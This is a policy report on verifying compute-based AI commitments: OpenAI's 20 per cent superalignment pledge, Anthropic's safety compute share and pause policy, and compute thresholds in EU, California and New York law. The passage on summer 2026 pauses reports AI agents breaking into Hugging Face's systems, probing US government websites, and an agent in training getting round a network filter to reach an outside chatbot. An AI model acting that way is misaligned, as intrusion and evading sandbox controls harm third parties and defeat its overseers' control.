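# Verifying commitments on the compute and other inputs used to develop AI

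## What an input commitment is and when to prefer one

An input commitment is a promise about the chips, computation, money or research staff used to develop artificial intelligence (AI). An output commitment is a promise about the result, for example that a company will not release a model that scores above some level on a test of skill at designing pathogens. An inspector verifying an input commitment examines chips, electricity and records of use, and much of this evidence exists before the model does. Verifying an output commitment requires examining the finished model and what people do with it.

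A ceiling is an input commitment that sets a maximum, such as a rule that nobody may train a model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Some laws already use such an amount to decide which models they cover. A floor sets a minimum. In 2023, for example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to research on keeping very capable AI under control. ("Compute" means both the computation that builds or runs AI systems and the chips that supply it.) A developer has an incentive to hide chips or disguise forbidden work under a ceiling, and to inflate the count under a floor, for example by recording ordinary product work as safety research.

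The party that claims to comply is the prover, and the party that checks the claim is the verifier. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for policing large training runs, uses these terms both for a company and its government and for two states. It assumes a prover that may profit from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. That assumption fits most of the cases that follow. A prover that does not mind being caught has to be dealt with through penalties rather than inspection.

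### Training, inference and the units of compute

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. The computer runs the network on some data, works out how to change the weights to improve the answer, changes them slightly, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Developers usually then train the model further on narrower material, such as people's ratings of its answers. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Experiments are smaller training runs and tests that teach researchers what to do in the large run. Capabilities R&D consists of experiments, the research around them, and the training of more capable models.

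Training a leading model takes far more compute than any one user's inference. But inference across all users generally takes many times as much compute as training did, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a survey of compute as a policy tool. So a limit on all of a company's chips restricts its service to customers as well as its research, while a limit on training alone requires someone to distinguish training from inference.

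Three units recur in this report. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. GPU stands for graphics processing unit, the kind of chip most AI runs on. H100-equivalents measure the computing power of a mixed stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip, that would match it. Two chips that are each half as powerful as an H100 count as one H100-equivalent.

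GPU-hours can be converted to FLOP by assuming a speed for each chip. If 10,000 chips run for 30 days, they use 10,000 × 30 × 24 = 7.2 million GPU-hours. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run comes to about 10²⁵ FLOP. Half as many of these chips could do the same run in 60 days. A ceiling on the size of a run therefore limits how much computation goes into one model, whereas a ceiling on the number of chips limits how fast a developer can do any computation.

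### Why compute is the usual choice

Four inputs go into an AI model: compute, data, algorithms (the methods and code by which the model learns) and talent (the people who put the other three together). Sastry and colleagues rate each input, as well as the trained model, on four properties that make an input governable.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
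| Can outsiders detect it? | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Can its holder exclude others from it? | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Can anyone quantify it? | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Do few suppliers control it? | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The survey's ratings are judgments, not measurements, but they have concrete reasons behind them, starting with the fact that compute is physical. A large training run uses thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a lot of power, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres drawing over 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary, and a chip running one party's work cannot run another's at the same time. Chips can also be counted, and they have published specifications for operations per second, memory,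 and the speed at which they pass data to one another.

The supply chain for advanced AI chips is also concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief that gives the views of the board's scientists, not the UN's. TSMC in turn relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. A verifier who wants to know how many chips exist therefore has only a few companies to check. Of the four properties, this one depends most on current circumstances, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that it could change.

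The other inputs lack most of these properties. Data and algorithms are information, and anyone who has a copy can easily make another. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Talent is hard to compare between people (citation counts favour some fields and older researchers), and civil liberties limit how closely a state may track or direct it. A commitment on headcount or research budgets is easy to write down, but headcount doesn't measure the things that matter, which are how good the researchers are and what they work on.

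A trained model is a file that can be hidden or stolen, and nobody can tell from the file what the model can do. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify directly, whereas outsiders could verify some things now or soon, including the amount of compute and its division between training and inference. Sastry and colleagues add that individual copies of a trained model run on little hardware, so a regulator who waits for deployment has to find every copy. Some harms don't need wide deployment, because a pathogen design can spread from one user and a model can do damage inside the company that built it. Controls on chemical precursors and nuclear material target inputs for similar reasons.

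### What contract theory adds

Economists have studied the same choice for decades, mostly in the case of employers and workers. A principal who wants an agent to do something must decide whether to pay for (or restrict) the agent's inputs or the results. As a rough rule, contracts on inputs work when the principal can see effort but cannot measure results well, and fail when the agent can fake the effort or replace it with something else. Formal work makes this rule more precise and in one place conflicts with it.

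*Should We Pay for Ecosystem Service Outputs, Inputs or Both?* (White and Hanley, 2016) models a regulator who pays farmers to protect native vegetation using two inputs, land set aside and conservation effort. If the regulator knows every farmer's costs, it does equally well by specifying the cheapest mix of land and effort (an input contract) or by specifying the result and letting the farmer find that mix (an output contract). If only the farmers know their costs, low-cost farmers can claim to have high costs and collect more than they need. An input contract then does at least as well as an output contract, because the regulator can ask high-cost farmers for a mix with less land, which makes their contract less attractive to low-cost farmers.

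This advantage disappears if an essential input can't be observed. In White and Hanley's case study, in Western Australia, an official can easily confirm that a farmer has fenced off a patch of bush but would struggle to prove in law whether the farmer weeds it. One remedy is to inspect, but each inspection costs money, and inspections work only if the chance of one times the fine for each missing unit of effort is at least what the farmer saves by leaving that unit out. White and Hanley find it cheaper to contract on both the land and the result, which are hard to fake. If output y depends on land x and effort e as y = xᵃeᵇ, anyone who knows x and y can calculate the effort, e = (y/xᵃ)^(1/b), without observing it.

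For AI, compute corresponds to land and research ingenuity to effort. A verifier who knows both the compute used to develop an AI system and its test scores learns something about how much better algorithms contributed, which the verifier can't see directly. This is a reason to combine input commitments with tests instead of choosing between them. The inference is much less precise than in the land-and-effort model, because nobody has a reliable formula that links compute and algorithms to what a system can do.

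*Input Versus Output Monitoring* (Khalil and Lawarree, 1995) shows that a principal does better by monitoring inputs if the principal is the residual claimant, the party who keeps whatever is left after paying the other, and by monitoring outputs if the agent is. This result doesn't directly apply to AI regulation, where it would favor monitoring outputs because AI companies keep the profit from their models. The principal in such models of contracting wants more of the product at less cost, whereas a limit on AI development exists because some of the product may be dangerous. The result also assumes that somebody can monitor the output. Still, it is a reason not to assume that commitments should cover inputs by default. The case for input commitments in AI depends on how poorly people can measure outputs, so it weakens as tests improve.

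A second body of theory deals with agents who have several tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers can spend time on basic skills, which the tests measure, or on higher-order thinking, which they do not. The best reward per unit of measured performance is then

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

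Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more work on the measured and the unmeasured task, respectively. C₁₂ is how much work on one task adds to the burden of further work on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast each task becomes more burdensome as the agent does more of it. The agent's dislike of risk is r, and σ₁² is the noise in the measurement. When the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, which lowers the numerator, and the reward should shrink. If the unmeasured task is valuable enough, the reward should fall to zero, even where the measurement is perfect. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more extreme result for a building contractor whose unmeasured care is essential to the job. Any bonus for punctuality draws all the contractor's attention away from care and leaves the job worthless, so the best contract pays a flat sum.

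A floor on safety compute resembles the teachers' problem. GPU-hours are measured, but the quality of the research and whether the best people work on it are not. A developer under pressure to meet the floor can run large, undemanding jobs while its strongest researchers work elsewhere, and a higher floor makes this more tempting.

The same theory gives more support to ceilings. A principal can encourage a task by rewarding it or by restricting the activities that compete with it, and Holmstrom and Milgrom find that principals should rely more on restrictions when performance is harder to measure. In their model, the activities worth forbidding are those that attract too much of the agent's attention, even though an hour spent on them can be more valuable than an hour spent on permitted activities. Advocates of a ceiling see capabilities R&D in much the same way, as valuable but too attractive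 to leave to each company's discretion.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that forbidding an activity is easier than limiting it. Their example is an office that bans personal calls because it could never enforce a limit of 2 per cent of working hours. Many proposed AI commitments are percentages, so a verifier must measure both the restricted activity and the total.

### Three questions for every later step

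Anyone checking an input commitment has to answer three questions, and a good answer to one does not make up for a bad answer to another.

To check that all the inputs are counted, a verifier needs a complete inventory, which lists every chip that a party owns, rents or otherwise controls. Shavit noted in 2023 that sellers had already delivered hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme needs and some perhaps impossible for any government to locate. A verifier can't expect to catch a run small enough to fit on chips missing from the inventory, because it leaves no trace on the others. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that developers can also rent capacity in another country.

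Verifying that inputs are used as claimed requires checking allocation, which is how the chips' time is divided among purposes. A complete inventory of the chips can't show this, because the same hardware can train a useful model or a dangerous one, and the two runs differ at most in code and data. Meters on the power supply and the network can confirm that chips are busy and how much they communicate, but not what they compute.

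Much of the current debate is about how developers allocate their compute and talent. In July 2026 over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI research, meaning to slow it deliberately. In a report responding to the request, IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank) calls the term vague and proposes a narrower meaning: set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and, once a developer crosses one, push compute and talent out of that research and into inference, new applications and safety work. The developer could keep the same number of chips throughout, so compliance would depend entirely on how it used them.

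The third question is whether the input still governs the result. A ceiling on compute limits capability only while capability depends on compute, and several things weaken that dependence. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Researchers developed the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with about as much compute and data as was available before it. Specialised systems can be dangerous in one domain even when built on a small budget. Fine-tuning can change what an existing model does with very little compute, and a copied model can be used without any training by its new holder. A ceiling also gives developers more reason to look for substitutes for compute. Shavit therefore says his own scheme is useful only if large-scale training remains the way to produce the most advanced models. He also reported in 2023 that extrapolation from compute could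 not yet reliably predict what a model would be able to do. Even a verifier who could answer the first two questions perfectly would therefore know more about the size of a training run than about how dangerous the resulting model was.

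## What AI companies have promised about their own compute

Probably the best-known input commitment by an AI company is OpenAI's promise, on 5 July 2023, to devote at least a set amount of compute to alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a new research team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve alignment within four years for systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI promised this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It did not specify a number of chips, a schedule within the four years or a method of counting, and it named nobody who would check that it kept the promise.

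In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI dissolved the team, which by then had about 25 members. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for the Fortune report *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. It got a much smaller amount from the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budget meetings, managers routinely refused.

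Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not answer his questions, but Leike's public statement after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" supports part of their account. The sources disagreed about when the problem began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost his influence in the company. Another said it had been there from the start. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported that the team's share of compute was around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

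The sources had reasons to stay anonymous. OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements under which it could take back equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI had never used the clause and was changing its paperwork. Still, only employees could compare the compute OpenAI had promised with what it provided, so these agreements weakened the only check on the promise.

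### How much compute was 20 per cent?

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent each year for four years, 5 per cent each year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years with the bulk in the fourth. Many outsiders understood the promise to be larger still, a fifth of all the compute OpenAI had. The South China Morning Post had a headline about a fifth of OpenAI's compute power, and AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quoted Leike as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

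To see how much these readings differ, suppose that OpenAI had secured 100,000 identical chips in July 2023 and that its chip count then doubled every year. Both numbers are made up. The table shows how many chips would be used for alignment all year under each reading.

| What "20%" could mean | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has that year | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 20% |
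| A fifth of the July 2023 chips, every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 5.3% |
| A fifth of one year's work by those chips, spread evenly | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.3% |
| The same total, mostly in the last year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 17,000 | 1.3% |

The largest total is fifteen times the smallest. "Secured" is also ambiguous, because it could mean only the chips already running or include those OpenAI had ordered or reserved with a cloud provider. If only 40,000 of the 100,000 chips were running in July 2023, every figure in the lower three rows could fall by 60 per cent.

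The age of the chips matters as well. If 20,000 of 100,000 chips are old models that run at a third of the speed of the others, that 20 per cent of the chips provides less than 8 per cent of the computing power. A team that got the oldest chips would therefore have received less computing power than a count of chips suggests.

### OpenAI's reply to the senators

In the summer of 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety practices. In the letter, which Senator Brian Schatz's office published, they asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if so, what steps it was taking. If not, they asked what percentage of its compute it was devoting to safety research.

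Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company continued to uphold the commitment, but gave no figure for what it had delivered. BNN Bloomberg (2024) described the promise as 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing resources over multiple years. This description left out the July 2023 baseline, although Kwon had written of resources that OpenAI "had secured". In a post that NDTV reproduced, Altman also left out the baseline and described the pledge as covering "safety efforts across the entire company".

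Altman's version differs from the original in two ways. One is easy to defend, because the 2023 announcement was never strictly a promise to a single team. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

The move from "superintelligence alignment" to "safety" is harder to defend. In 2023 OpenAI said the new work would add to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation. If the existing work counts as "safety", OpenAI could meet part of the floor with work it would have done anyway.

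Kahn's reporting makes it very likely that the superalignment team got far less compute than most people thought OpenAI had promised. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke the promise it published, because the four years from the announcement end in July 2027, and until then the company can say that most of the compute is still to come. After that, an outsider would still need to know how many chips OpenAI had in 2023 and which work it counted toward the promise.

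### Promises to pause

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used to pledge that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In effect, it set a ceiling of zero on further development whenever safeguards fell short. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

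In the new text, Anthropic describes measures that it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. The text also introduces Frontier Safety Roadmaps, plans for improving security, alignment and safeguards. Anthropic calls the goals in them "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and says it will grade its own progress in public. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reported that Anthropic had dropped its "centerpiece safety pledge", on the same day that news broke that the US defence secretary was pressing Anthropic to give the military unrestrained access to Claude. The timing doesn't show that one caused the other.

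There is a reasonable argument for the change. If one company stops and its rivals don't, the most advanced models will come from companies that may be less careful. A pledge that a company would abandon under pressure is also worth little. But companies can easily avoid having to pause under the new condition. If several are close together, none has a significant lead, so none has to pause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's draft federal AI bill, includes the change in a list of reasons to doubt the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying a model called Mythos.

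The old pledge wasn't easy to check either, because Anthropic itself judged whether its safeguards were adequate. Removing the pledge in the revision therefore didn't reduce outside verification.

Several actual pauses followed that summer. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI responded by pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The pause covered training meant to prepare the latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned run of this kind stayed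 on hold until 28 August.

Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had paused its use of higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These environments are the simulated settings in which a model attempts its tasks.

In September OpenAI announced another, wider pause. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training had got around a network filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any inference in which they used tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition that only OpenAI can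 judge.

Outsiders had little evidence of any of these pauses beyond the companies' statements. The White House accord that both companies signed on 29 September is voluntary. Neither company's announcement included a figure for how much compute was paused, and the amount may have been small. If the work that OpenAI paused in August had been using a tenth of its chips, two weeks of that work would have used about 0.4 per cent of a year's compute. OpenAI could also have moved the chips straight to other research without outsiders seeing any change.

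State attorneys general may be able to act as an outside check on OpenAI, because they obtained commitments about its safety and security decisions when it restructured. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a report on OpenAI's compliance, argues that these commitments cover the choices OpenAI's staff made after the July incident, including how quickly to resume training. The nonprofit that controls such decisions is accountable for them, so an attorney general could ask for the records of a pause. Because the commitments don't specify a number of GPU-hours, the attorney general would be judging whether the decision was sound.

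### Anthropic's 6 per cent

Two years later, Anthropic published the kind of figure that the senators had wanted from OpenAI. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (17 September 2026) estimated that about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July had gone to safety work. This work included alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

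Much AI research serves both safety and capability, so the share of compute a company reports for safety depends on how it classifies that work. Anthropic counted compute that advanced both equally as capability work and therefore called its figures conservative, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If such work took another 10 per cent of research compute, a company that counted it as safety would report 16 per cent for the same week. Anthropic's choice is better for setting a floor on safety compute, because it gives a company no credit for relabelling dual-purpose work.

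The 6 per cent is a share of R&D compute, whereas OpenAI's 20 per cent was a share of all the compute it had secured. If R&D uses half of a company's compute, 6 per cent of R&D compute is 3 per cent of its total. Comparing the two numbers requires knowing how much compute goes to customers.

A single week is also a small sample, and the share can change without any change in safety research. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips in R&D and uses 6,000 of them for safety work. A training run on 40,000 chips ends, and the company moves those chips to serving customers. The safety share rises from 6 to 10 per cent (6,000 out of 60,000), although safety researchers have the same number of chips as before. Readers would need figures for a series of weeks, including totals in GPU-hours, to distinguish such swings from a real change in priorities.

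Anthropic published a second number, 12 per cent, which reporters interpreted differently. Soni and Infobae give it as the safety share of research that AI itself carried out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports it as the share of R&D compute that went to AI-driven research of every kind. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, combines the two numbers and says that 6 to 12 per cent of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring.

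Soni's version is probably right. If so, AI-led research took at most about half of R&D compute, since otherwise the safety work within it would alone exceed 6 per cent of the total. As with OpenAI's pledge, much of the confusion is about what the percentage is a share of.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of effort on safety. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. Twenty researchers studying how a model might deceive its overseers may use very little compute. A low share of compute spent on safety research is therefore weak evidence of neglect, though a share that fell over several years would be stronger evidence.

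Anthropic reported a share but did not promise to keep it at any level, and said it would expect the figures to shift if companies agreed to slow down together. No one outside the company had verified the estimate when it was published. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor these and other measurements, with access like that of its own risk-assessment teams. If the evaluators can see the underlying job records, they could check the 6 per cent figure.

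### Fixed shares and outside funding

Some people would set rules based on such a measurement. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic also discussed reserving resources for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents.

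Committing a share of the budget rather than a share of compute has the advantage that accountants already audit spending. The budget also covers salaries, so research that needs few chips counts toward the commitment. But a company that uses its own chips must set the price it charges itself for them. If it charges $4 for an hour on an old chip when the market price is $2, it can report twice the safety spending for the same work. A commitment in GPU-hours, adjusted for each chip's computing power, avoids this problem.

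The share of compute used for safety can also rise because the rest of R&D shrinks, as in the example of the 40,000 chips. Whoever writes a rule may want this. IFP's pacing proposal relies on such a shift once a developer crosses a threshold, and doesn't need a permanent safety quota.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates a similar shift with two imaginary companies. The company that isn't pacing uses 66 per cent of its compute for capabilities R&D. The one that is pacing uses 20 per cent for capabilities R&D and 51 per cent for serving customers, which leaves 29 per cent for everything else, including safety research. A ceiling on capabilities work therefore frees compute that could go to safety research, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

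Outside funders can pay for safety researchers' compute directly. The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute, offers researchers cloud-computing credits as well as grants. A funder can easily check how much compute researchers use, because the cloud provider meters each account. Checking what they use it for is harder. The funder can approve a research plan beforehand and compare the results with the bill afterwards, but it can't tell from the bill whether the experiments were useful.

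Grants also give the funder no say in how a company uses its own chips. Outside researchers may lack access to the most capable models, and a company could cite their work as a reason to do less itself.

### The pledge as an auditor would need it

An auditor would need fairly ordinary records. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. Dean and Larsen describe a database behind such a report that records the GPU-hours, chip type, user, model and kind of work for each job. With records like these, OpenAI could have written its pledge as follows.

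> Annex A lists every chip that we owned, rented or had under contract on 5 July 2023 and gives their total in H100-equivalents, S. In each quarter (2,190 hours) until July 2027, we will offer at least 0.2 × S × 2,190 H100-equivalent hours to research on the alignment of superintelligent AI. Work on the safety of products we already sell does not count, nor does work that advances safety and capability equally. We will log every job, every request for compute from alignment researchers, and our answer to each request. Within 60 days of the end of each quarter, an outside auditor with full access to these logs will publish the hours requested, refused and used. If use falls below the minimum in a quarter in which we refused a request, we have broken this commitment and will make up the missing hours in the next quarter.

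This version uses the reading in the second row of the table, a fifth of the July 2023 chips every year. Of the readings that give researchers a steady supply, it is the closest to the original wording. With 100,000 H100-equivalents in Annex A, the minimum is 43.8 million hours a quarter. A team that received 2 per cent of that stock would have had about 4.4 million hours, and the auditor could have published the gap before the end of 2023. A company that wanted the promise to grow with the company would replace S with its current inventory. In the fourth year of the example, it would then owe researchers 160,000 chips instead of 20,000.

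The rule here on what counts is short, and a real one would need far more detail. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities work than misclassify capabilities work as harmless, and the exclusion of mixed work follows the same principle.

The log of requests gives the company less reason to fill the quota with large jobs of little value, because it doesn't have to use up hours that no researcher wants. It only has to stop refusing researchers' requests while it is below the minimum. Kahn's sources say OpenAI refused such requests. The company could still keep requests low by keeping the team small or discouraging its members from making them. Opening the unclaimed hours to outside researchers would make both tactics less useful.

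The company would also gain by leaving chips out of Annex A, because each missing chip lowers the minimum by a fifth of that chip's time. So the auditor would have to check the annex against purchase orders, delivery records and cloud contracts before checking how the company used the chips.

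## Choosing the quantity and setting the limit

A ceiling on compute can apply to the FLOP used in a single training run, the number of chips in one cluster (a group of chips with fast enough connections to work together on one job), all the compute a company uses for capabilities R&D, or the share of the company's total compute that goes to capabilities R&D. Comparing these limits requires converting models and chips into FLOP.

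### Estimating the compute in a training run

One method starts from the model. Its size is its number of parameters, another name for the weights, and developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, a language model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. In training, working out how to change the weights takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

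C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with a trillion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens of training text takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. For these, N is the number in use, and anyone who puts in the full number will get far too high an answer.

The other method refines the conversion from GPU-hours to FLOP by splitting each chip's speed into two parts:

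C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, which is well below 1 because chips spend time waiting for data. An H100 has a peak of about 990 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s do 100,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. They reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. At 30 per cent utilisation, they would take 39 days.

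An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a verifier who sees only chips and dates, and assumes 16-bit training, could underestimate a run's compute by half. Comparing the chip-based estimate with one based on the developer's figures for parameters and tokens helps to catch such errors. If those figures give 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP while the chip records give 10²⁶, the developer has to explain the difference, which could be failed attempts or an undeclared model.

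The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the EU's AI law applies to developers and set out both methods. The Commission prefers training compute to separate thresholds for model size and data because compute combines the two in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

### What each limit misses

A company with a million H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent utilisation can do about 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. Under a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP per training run, it could still complete about 125 runs just below the limit if it did nothing else. A limit on single runs therefore does little to restrict experiments, and it doesn't restrict inference at all. Its advantage is that the compute used to develop one model is a better indicator of what that model can do than any company-wide total.

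A limit on cluster size is easier to check, since an inspector can count the chips in a building. But, like any limit on chips, it only slows a developer down. With a limit of 10,000 H100s per cluster, the run in the example takes 292 days instead of 29. Developers could also connect several clusters over ordinary network links, and improvements in this technique, called decentralised training, would weaken the limit further. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives decentralised training as an example of research that governments might want to prohibit for this reason.

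A limit on total compute for capabilities R&D covers experiments and failed runs as well as the final training run, so it also slows the search for better algorithms. It requires a complete inventory and a rule for classifying every job as capabilities work or not. It doesn't account for how well a company uses its allowance, so two companies with the same number of GPU-hours can still make very different progress.

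Setting the limit as a share applies the same percentage to every company, but it lets the allowance grow with the company. Lifland gives the example of capping AI R&D at 10 per cent of compute. For the company with a million H100-equivalents, that is 100,000 chips, enough for a 10²⁶ run every 29 days. If the company buys another million chips to serve customers, its allowance doubles and it can do two such runs in the same time. A share also favours companies that are already the largest. A rival with 50,000 chips would have 5,000 for research and need about 19 months for one run.

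One remedy is to adjust the shares as capability changes. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the US government require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research whose code and outputs they publish, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. The government would measure how capable the leading models are and change the minimums if the models were improving too fast. The percentages are tentative (the proposal took about a week to draft), but the approach doesn't require anyone to guess the right shares at the start.

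### The thresholds now in law

Laws in the EU, California and New York each set a compute threshold in FLOP. Developers that cross it take on extra duties, but none of the laws prohibits training above it. They therefore show how legislators count compute, but not how well a limit on it works.

Article 51 of the European Union's *AI Act* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model for serious risks, work to reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, and provide its compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025).

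When the original developer trains a model further, the EU treats the result as the same model, however much training the developer adds. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that this holds before and after release and covers work that others do on the developer's behalf. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a different company that modifies the model becomes a provider, with legal duties of its own, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out that figure for a model above the 10²⁵ threshold, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025).

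The one-third test gives an odd result for very large models. If the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, another company could use 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it and still fall below the test's threshold. That is nearly twice the amount that triggers the EU's strictest duties for a new model. Few companies modify models on that scale today.

*California SB 53* (2025) uses a higher threshold, 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then given another 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning would therefore reach the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. The law's duties include reporting serious safety incidents to the state and, for companies with revenue above $500 million, publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic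 risks.

New York's RAISE Act now has the same threshold and way of counting, after the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced an earlier version. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also defines a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which makes it harder for cooperating companies to split a run between them.

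Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes two differences in the earlier version of the law. First, a model had to pass 10²⁶ operations and also cost more than $100 million in compute. The 29-day run above takes 70 million GPU-hours, which costs $140 million at $2 an hour and $98 million at $1.40, so cheaper chips alone could have exempted a model. Legislators closed that gap by dropping the cost test. Second, the earlier version also covered any model trained on the outputs of a model above the threshold, a method called distillation. Legislators dropped that clause too, which matters for whether the threshold stays effective.

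A threshold gives developers a reason to stop just short of it, or to choose whichever estimate is lower. Outsiders would struggle to detect either, because the leading companies rarely publish their training compute and the EU's notifications go to the Commission. Several reported totals just under 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ would be a warning sign. The incentive is probably weak for now. California's legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so passing the threshold adds fairly little to what they do. A ceiling that stopped a training run would create a much stronger incentive, so companies' behaviour under the present laws is a poor guide to how they would respond to one.

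### How quickly a fixed limit loses force

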